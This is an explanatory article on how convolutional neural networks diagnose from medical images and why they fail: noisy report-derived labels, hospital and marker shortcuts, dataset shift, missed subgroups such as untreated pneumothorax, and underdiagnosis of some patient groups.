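# Safety and reliability of convolutional neural networks in medical diagnosis

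## How does a convolutional network turn a medical image into a diagnosis?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that applies small learned filters across an image, layer after layer, and then produces a score for each diagnosis. Hospitals and screening programmes use CNNs to read mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, skin images and slides of cells. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, date the technique's dominance to the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest to name the objects in photographs. Within a few years, researchers had reported expert-level results in diabetic eye disease, skin lesions and the spread of cancer to lymph nodes. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Not all of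 these devices contain a CNN, and makers do not always disclose what kind of AI they use.

Many of the ways these systems fail trace back to a particular step in the computation, so it helps to follow one image through.

### One chest X-ray, step by step

In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues released 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. They trained a CNN to score each image for 14 observations, including fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis).

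The computer receives that patient's X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A chest X-ray usually measures about 2000 by 3000 pixels, according to *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which describes a similar collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Irvin and colleagues fed their network images of 320 by 320 pixels, or about 100,000 numbers instead of six million, so fine detail was lost before the network processed the images.

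The first layer slides filters over this grid. A filter is a small square of weights, typically three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter might hold −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. The products sum to zero over an even patch of grey. The sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 20 = 540 over a vertical border, such as the edge of the heart, where brightness jumps from 20 on the left to 200 on the right. The grid of these sums is called a feature map, and this one has large positive values at vertical edges like that. The network then sets negative values to zero, because without a non-linear step of some kind, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

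The next layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so its filters can respond to combinations of edges, and those in later layers can respond to textures and shapes. Pooling between groups of layers replaces each two-by-two block of values with its maximum or average. This halves the height and width of the maps, so each later filter covers a larger part of the chest.

Irvin and colleagues tried four architectures and got the best results from DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers. Its distinguishing feature is that each layer within a block receives the feature maps of all the layers before it, which makes a deep network easier to train and reduces the number of weights (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity*). In the paper's version for everyday photographs, the maps shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7. The same halvings turn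 a 320-pixel X-ray into about a thousand maps, each 10 by 10.

The network averages each of those maps down to one number. The last layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights for each diagnosis and adds them up. The result is the logit, a raw number that can take any value, positive or negative. For a single yes-or-no finding, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a score between 0 and 1:

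score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Developers use a separate sigmoid for each finding when a patient can have several at once. Where exactly one class should win, they use the softmax function, which compares the logits of all K classes:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the scores unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The scores always sum to 1, so a softmax network trained on three chest diagnoses will divide the entire score among them even when the image is an X-ray of a knee.

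For pleural effusion, Irvin and colleagues used a softmax over two classes, present and absent. One of their patients scored 0.936 on the frontal view, which corresponds to a "present" logit about 2.7 above the "absent" one. The side view scored 0.939, and the system uses the higher score.

A threshold turns the score into a diagnosis. This patient's score of 0.936 counts as positive at a threshold of 0.5 and negative at 0.95. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. The formula doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.936 means a 94 per cent chance of effusion, so that has to be checked by measurement.

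### Training, and where the labels come from

Nobody designs the filters. The network starts with random weights, or with weights from a network trained on photographs, and adjusts them on images whose labels are known. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. For one finding with label y (1 if present, 0 if absent) and score p it is

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

If the label is "effusion", the loss is 0.07 for a score of 0.936, 2.3 for a score of 0.1 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Irvin and colleagues used 16 images for each step and went through the whole collection three times. Developers normally hold back a validation set, for choosing between versions of the network, and a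 test set, which they should ideally use only once.

This procedure teaches the network to reproduce its labels, whether or not they are accurate. For cancer, the strongest label comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* covers 186 studies of CNNs in cancer imaging. Half used a definitive clinical standard, and about three-quarters of those used tissue examination alone. Doctors rarely biopsy people whose images look normal, so a label of "healthy" often has to be based on other evidence. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists options such as follow-up examinations, another kind of scan, or the patient's later course.

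Expert panels are the common substitute. Irvin and colleagues tested their network on 500 examinations, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer. A panel is needed because single readers disagree a good deal. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites kappa values between 0.24 and 0.63 for agreement between readers of chest X-rays, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

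Panels are too expensive for hundreds of thousands of images, so the training labels in both chest X-ray collections come from software that searches the radiologists' written reports. The CheXpert software looks for phrases that name a finding, then applies rules to decide whether the report describes it as present, absent or uncertain. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" should be labelled uncertain, but a cruder rule based on the word "exclude" would mark the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) as absent. Uncertain labels are common, and for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) they outnumber positive ones, at 12.8 per cent of training examinations compared with 6.8 per cent.

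A label can match the report and still be wrong about the image. Wang and colleagues checked their text-mining method against human annotations of reports and found that 100 per cent of its cardiomegaly labels and 99 per cent of its atelectasis labels were correct. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 images per label from the expanded version of the same collection. The images supported 70 per cent of the cardiomegaly labels and 80 per cent of the atelectasis labels under a permissive rule, but only 52 and 50 per cent by the standards of ordinary practice. For emphysema, a lung disease, the permissive figure was 14 per cent, because most of those patients had air under the skin, which is also called emphysema. Oakden-Rayner attributes the wider gap between labels and images to the fact that radiologists do not list every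 finding in their reports. They leave out what the referring doctor already knows, and sometimes write only that nothing has changed.

Large language models now extract labels from radiology reports more accurately than the older rule-based software. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports an accuracy of 98 to 99 per cent on reports of arm X-rays, against error rates of up to 10 per cent for rule-based software. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4 per cent of the time overall, but only 79.4 per cent of the time for enlarged lymph nodes. When radiologists reviewed a sample of the lymph-node disagreements, they agreed with the model's label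 in 91 of 99. The radiologists were also judging the text, and better extraction cannot recover findings that were left out of the report.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A threshold and a trusted label sort every case into one of four groups. A true positive has the disease and scores above the threshold, while a false negative has the disease but scores below it. A false positive is a healthy person who scores above the threshold, and a true negative is a healthy person who scores below it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system classifies as positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative.

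Take 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent have the disease, and a system with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent:

| | Disease (100) | No disease (9,900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System positive | 90 found | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| System negative | 10 missed | 9,405 cleared | 9,415 |

A patient with a positive result wants to know the chance of actually having the disease. Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives this chance, which is called the positive predictive value. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15 per cent. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, is 99.9 per cent. Both values depend on how common the disease is in the population tested. If 10 per cent of the people had the disease, the same system would find 900 cases and raise 450 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would be 67 per cent. Accuracy,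 the share of all results that are right, is a poor guide when disease is rare. This system is right about 95 per cent of the time, but a program that labelled everyone healthy would be right 99 per cent of the time.

All these figures change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An early network by Wang and colleagues scored only 0.52 for pneumonia, which appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of their images. The AUC rose to 0.63 when they gave the scarce positive labels more weight in the loss.

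Irvin and colleagues' network reached 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.85 for atelectasis. It outperformed each of three radiologists on effusion, cardiomegaly and fluid in the lungs, but not their combined vote. All three radiologists outperformed it on atelectasis. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the radiologists were at a disadvantage because they worked without the patient's history or earlier images.

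The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a patient's score of 0.9 becomes 0.45. It also does not depend on prevalence, so a network with a high AUC can still produce the 495 false alarms in the table.

### Screening, and the jobs a system can do

Much of the best evidence on these systems comes from breast screening, which has its own safeguards and way of counting misses. In double reading, the standard in European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and settle disagreements through discussion or a further reader. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading, with moderate certainty in the evidence.

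An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. In England, women receive an invitation to breast screening every three years. Screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 3 more per 1,000 appear as interval cancers, according to the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, updated in November 2024. The programme therefore finds roughly three-quarters of the cancers diagnosed by the next round.

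On review, about 80 per cent of interval cancers show nothing on the earlier mammogram, 13 per cent show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them as normal, and 7 per cent show a cancer that most readers would have caught. The 2024 guidance uses "false negative" only for the 7 per cent. An NHS explanation from 2020, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, also includes the subtle cases, which brings the figure to 20 per cent, or about 1,200 women a year. Figures for "missed" cancers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

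A CNN can play several roles in this process. As a detection aid, it marks suspicious areas or shows a score while a clinician reads the image. In triage, its score is used to sort images, for instance by moving urgent ones to the front of the queue, or by sending low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist and high-scoring ones to two. As a second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and people settle the cases where it and the remaining radiologist disagree. As a sole reader, it issues results on images that no clinician looks at. The consequences of a false negative depend heavily on the role, because a radiologist may still spot what a detection aid missed, while no clinician checks a sole reader's result before it reaches the patient. The European guideline group suggests adding AI support to double reading and suggests against replacing double reading with one radiologist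 plus AI, both based on evidence it rates as very low certainty.

### CNNs in 2026

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, are now used alongside CNNs. Transformers equal or beat CNNs when the training set is large enough, according to *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework* (2025), but *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) notes that they often need more data to do so. Results on smaller sets are mixed. In *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), CNNs averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on pneumonia in chest X-rays, against 95.6 for transformers, while transformers averaged 89.2 per cent on brain tumours, against 72.6 for CNNs. Other models draft the whole report, and *Comparative Evaluation of Generative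 AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) grades such drafts by extracting findings from the text under 76 headings and, again, counting hits and misses. A transformer classifier extracts features differently from a CNN but still uses a weighted sum, a softmax or sigmoid, a threshold, and training by cross-entropy on the same imperfect labels. Doubts about what a softmax score means, or whether it is reliable for new patients, therefore apply to any classifier that ends in a softmax. Newer systems can also inherit a classifier's errors. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a language model that checks written reports against an image classifier's scores and may follow a score that is clinically wrong.

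## Why does a network that tests well fail on new images?

Developers usually measure a network's accuracy on a test set from the same hospitals as its training images. The result is a fair guide to accuracy on new patients only if their images resemble the test images. Images from another hospital, or from a new scanner in the same hospital, often differ, and accuracy can fall sharply. One reason is that the network may have learned to recognise something other than the disease.

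### How training rewards shortcuts

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the score and the label, not on how the network arrived at the score. Suppose dermatologists tend to place a ruler next to lesions that look cancerous. A filter that responds to the ruler will lower the loss, and training will strengthen it just as it would strengthen a filter that responds to an irregular border. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* mentions a skin-cancer network that had learned to respond to rulers in this way. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

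A network can substantially reduce its loss by learning which hospital an image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels applied to 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, or about 10 per cent overall. A program that gives every image a score of 0.10 has an average loss of 0.33. A program that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image 0.342 and every NIH image 0.012 has an average loss of 0.22, which is a third lower.

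Shortcuts may also be easier to learn than the disease. A metal marker looks much the same in every X-ray, while pneumonia can be faint and varied. Zech and colleagues add that shrinking X-rays, in their case to 224 by 224 pixels, removes detail, which can make a network rely more on other cues. An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem, because the shortcut predicts the label there too.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

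Zech and colleagues trained the same kind of CNN on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They tested each version on new patients from those hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The table shows each version's AUC for detecting pneumonia.

| Training images | New patients, same source | The other hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
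| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Most of the apparent gain from training on both hospitals' images came from telling the hospitals apart. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 across the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, about the same as the single-hospital networks. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without any image, gave an AUC of 0.861, because about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH.

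When the researchers set the threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the combined network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of patients without pneumonia at the two hospitals whose images it was trained on, and 77 per cent in Indiana.

A separate CNN, trained to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

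These results show that the network could have used the hospital as a shortcut, and a further experiment gives stronger evidence that it did. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5 per cent with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 per cent and the NIH 0.1 per cent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

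The risk remains even when a network is trained for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

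### COVID-19 and melanoma

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. One dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with the NIH X-rays. The other drew on two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, which the researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts.

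Both networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell to 0.76 for one network and 0.70 for the other when each was tested on the other's dataset. The networks might not have been at fault, because images chosen for publication probably show more obvious disease than X-rays of people who simply tested positive. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

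DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and one without COVID-19. The score for the image without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 0.5 (logits of −13.86 and −0.01). Of 1,000 swaps using random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. The networks probably used some real signs of disease as well, since software trained to convert one class of image into the other changed the cloudiness of the lungs along with the markers. But the researchers concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

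Skin images allow a cleaner comparison, because the same lesion can be photographed with and without the suspected shortcut. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin.

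| Image | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. It raised the scores of many moles above a fixed threshold, but most melanomas still ranked above them. Checking only the AUC would therefore have missed most of the problem. Winkler and colleagues suggest that inked lesions were more often melanomas in the training images, which would make ink a shortcut. Other shortcuts cause missed diagnoses. For example, a network that detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it can overlook patients who don't yet have a drain.

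### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Networks can also exploit cues that are harder to see than markers, ink and rulers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which networks that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans exploited the patient's sex and race, even where a person could not see the cues.

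Researchers can look for some hidden shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detective" networks that respond to one specific property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can find only shortcuts that someone has built a detective for.

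Developers increasingly adapt one large pre-trained model to many diagnoses. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the original model can carry over to all of them.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the images or patients used to develop a network and those it is later used on. A network that relies on a shortcut becomes less accurate when shift breaks the link between the shortcut and the disease. Shift can also reduce the accuracy of a network that uses only genuine signs of disease, if those signs look different in the new images.

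Acquisition shift is a change in how the images are made. Scanners, exposure settings, image processing and file compression vary between hospitals. In pathology, if clinics with different mixes of patients use different scanners to digitise their slides, the scanner used can indicate how severe the cancer is. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study plan for grading prostate biopsies, treats this as an important risk. Even a single device changes over time. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on a technique that combines light and ultrasound, lists ageing sensors, software updates and maintenance among the possible causes. If a study examines all its healthy volunteers first and its patients later, the age of the sensor could predict the diagnosis.

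The patient mix changes when different kinds of people have the test. The Mount Sinai patients in the pneumonia study had an average age of 63, and most of their X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, with an average age of 50. Pneumonia was less common among them and may have been milder. A change in prevalence also affects whether the network's score can be read as a probability.

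The disease can also look different in new images. An early infection may leave fainter traces than an advanced one, and a new variant or treatment can change how the disease typically looks. Sometimes the definition of the disease differs between datasets. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

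In practice, the equipment, the patients and the disease often change at the same time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray network on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered an overlapping period but ran eleven months longer. We cannot tell from the drop alone which of these had changed.

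### Two photographs of the same lesion

A network can also give conflicting results when the patient, the clinic and the disease are the same. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained CNNs to distinguish melanomas from moles. The CNNs matched or outperformed dermatologists on standard measures. In one collection from a Veterans Affairs clinic, 79 lesions had more than one photograph from the same visit. For 24 of them (30 per cent), the network classified one photograph as melanoma and another as harmless.

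The researchers also rotated and flipped images and adjusted their brightness and contrast. These changes led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5 to 22 per cent of lesions, depending on the test set. The median change in score was 0.014, but a small change can reverse the result for a lesion that scores near the threshold. These were research networks, not commercial products, and nearly all the variation was of a kind any clinic would produce. People can also make a network give the wrong answer by deliberately altering an image, sometimes too subtly for a viewer to notice.

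### Can better training prevent it?

The simplest remedy is to remove the shortcut from the images. Physics World reports that the radiologist Paul Yi and collaborators did this with 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands, which carry printed labels identifying the side or the radiographer. Covering the labels with a black box raised the AUC for detecting abnormalities from 0.844 to 0.857. Developers can do this only when they know what the shortcut is and where it appears. The pneumonia study found traces of the hospital across most of the image.

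The pneumonia results count only partly against the common recommendation to train on images from several hospitals. The combined network had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It would have been a mistake, however, to expect 0.931 there. Adding hospitals helps most when each has a similar share of diseased patients, because the network then gains no advantage from recognising the hospital. DeGrave and Janizek accordingly advise every participating institution to supply both positive and negative cases (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). They found that better data had a sizeable effect on performance, while changing the network's architecture had little.

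Developers also use augmentation, training on altered copies of each image, such as rotated or brightened ones. Young and colleagues trained their networks this way, but the same types of change still disrupted the networks' predictions. They suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many ways to transform an image. Averaging a network's scores over several altered copies of each test image did not improve the AUC.

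Newer methods try to train the network to ignore shortcuts. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) separates the features that indicate disease from those that reflect several shortcuts at once, and reports success on three collections of MRI scans and X-rays. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in training images and used a second, specialist network to guide the one being trained. Its method had the best AUC on test images where the planted feature appeared equally often with and without disease. A network trained on clean images did markedly worse on those test images than on clean ones, so an unfamiliar artefact can impair even a network that never learned it as a shortcut.

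Success with planted shortcuts is encouraging, but real shortcuts are harder to isolate. In the early COVID-19 datasets, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a network that could not distinguish the sources could not distinguish the diagnoses either. As DeGrave and colleagues point out, this rules out a popular group of methods that train a network to ignore where an image came from.

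### Heat maps and their limits

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a score, which seems to offer a direct check for shortcuts. *Nuances of Interpreting X-ray Analysis by Deep Learning* (Valsson and Arandjelović, 2022) explains a common method called Grad-CAM. The program runs the image through the network and saves the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by how strongly the score for one diagnosis would respond to a small change in that map. It combines the weighted maps into a single grid, sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest and lays the result over the image. For a 224-pixel X-ray, the grid may have only seven cells on each side, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

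Heat maps can reveal obvious shortcuts. In Yi's study, a radiologist examined the maps for 500 test images and found that 89 per cent of them emphasised the printed labels. After the researchers covered the labels and retrained the network, 91 per cent of the maps emphasised bones and other anatomy.

However, the maps do not measure how much the network's accuracy depends on the highlighted area. A network trained on the labels alone reached an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.844 for the original network, so much of the original network's accuracy must have come from the anatomy.

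A map that highlights the right place can also mislead, because it shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. *Mask of Truth* tested CNNs on medical images with different regions blanked out. The effect on the AUC gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma, an eye disease. The glaucoma heat maps did not rule out shortcuts, since a network could focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there. Cues such as age or sex pose the same problem, because they may be visible in the tissue a doctor would examine. A more direct test is to edit a suspected feature and measure the change in score, as in the marker swaps.

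### Testing at other hospitals

External validation, testing a network on patients from hospitals not involved in its development, revealed the failures in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks. But it can miss a shortcut that works at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest at both new and familiar hospitals. If either is linked to the disease at both sites, a network that relies on it will pass the test.

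Portable X-rays are a plausible example. Hospitals tend to use them for patients who are too ill to move, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues note that a network could learn to give portable images higher scores and remain accurate across hospitals, but its scores would give doctors little new information. Comparing patients who had the same kind of scan would help show whether a network is doing this.

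An external test also needs enough people with the disease. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The two single-hospital networks showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real drop.

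## Which patients and which forms of disease does it miss?

A network that finds 98 per cent of hip fractures can still miss one in ten of an uncommon kind, because uncommon cases barely change the overall figure. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). It arises when one label, such as "fracture" or "lung cancer", covers several forms of disease that look different and carry different risks, and nobody has recorded which form each patient has.

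In one example, a CNN trained to detect hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist then sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. In the table below, the last column is calculated from the other two, and a fracture can belong to more than one group.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity | Missed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% | 12 |
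| Cervical (neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% | 7 |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% | 4 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% | 1 |

Cervical fractures made up 13 per cent of the total but more than half of the misses. Sensitivity differed significantly between the groups but the AUC did not, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the disparity.

### Finding the hidden groups

The most thorough method is to list the important forms of a disease in advance and label every test case accordingly, as the radiologist did with the fractures. This takes a lot of expert time and cannot reveal a group that nobody thought to list. An expert can instead look for patterns in the network's mistakes, which takes less time, but a rare and dangerous form may produce too few mistakes to stand out. Software can also sort the test images into clusters, using the values the network computes just before its last layer,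 and compare the error rates. Someone then has to work out what the images in a cluster with a high error rate have in common.

One reason a network performs poorly on a group is that the group is rare in its training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated this by removing three-quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday photographs. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 percentage points, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4.

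CNNs can also perform poorly on common forms of disease. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a CNN had an AUC of 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, although joint disease was about four times as common. Joint disease is harder to see on an X-ray than metal, and only 60 per cent of cases of it were originally labelled abnormal. This gap probably harms few patients, since degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent.

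### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

The gap is more dangerous for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a CNN trained on the NIH chest X-rays that had an AUC of 0.87 for this condition. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a specificity of 50 per cent, the network missed 1 per cent of cases with a drain and 15 per cent of those without.

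The model used the drain as a shortcut, so it worked best for patients who were already being treated and least needed a diagnosis. It did worse on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal. The test cases were chosen appropriately and reflected the hospital's own mix of pneumothorax patients, so a developer could have reported the 0.87 in good faith, and a regulator could have accepted it.

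Clustering would have helped here, because drains appeared in 84 per cent of the images in a low-error cluster but only 17 per cent of those in a high-error cluster. The same method did not separate the joint disease or the metal implants in the bone X-rays, so when clustering finds no problem, that is weak evidence that none exists. Across the datasets, the researchers found relative differences in performance of more than 20 per cent on clinically important groups.

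Such gaps can sometimes be avoided. A later network that can detect up to 124 findings on chest X-rays did about as well in several clinically important pneumothorax subgroups as it did overall. But developers can check this only if they know which subgroup each case belongs to. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore calls for test sets that record each case's subgroup. Tissue slides pose the same problem. According to *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a network trained on slides labelled only "cancer" or "no cancer" may consistently miss rare or aggressive variants despite a high AUC.

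### Patients wrongly cleared as healthy

The hidden group can also be a group of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained CNNs on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of cases with disease that the network labels "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present.

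Only one collection, from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups; Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, so the network was biased towards labelling them healthy. If it had only been less accurate for these patients, it would have made more errors of both kinds.

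The pattern for age and sex was similar in the Stanford collection but not in the NIH one, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH figure for the over-80s is based on very few images. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, so its patients are unusual.

### Different patients, biased labels or worse detection?

A network can miss disease more often in one group without being worse at reading that group's images. In the Boston data, Black patients were on average five years younger than White patients, and 38 per cent of their images were labelled "no finding", compared with 29 per cent of White patients' images. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on test images resampled so that the racial groups matched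 in age and disease prevalence.

| Share of diseased cases missed | Black | White | Black, matched | White, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, Boston | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Any disease, Stanford | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | 21% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford | 29% | 23% | 28% | 22% |

Matching removed most or all of the gap for "any disease", which suggests that the mix of patients caused it. The network also tended to group younger patients with "no finding". For pleural effusion, a gap of five or six percentage points remained.

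A gap affects patients even where the mix of patients explains it. If the Boston hospital used this network with this threshold, it would wrongly clear 25 per cent of diseased images from Black patients and 19 per cent of those from White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that such a gap is a disadvantage whatever its cause.

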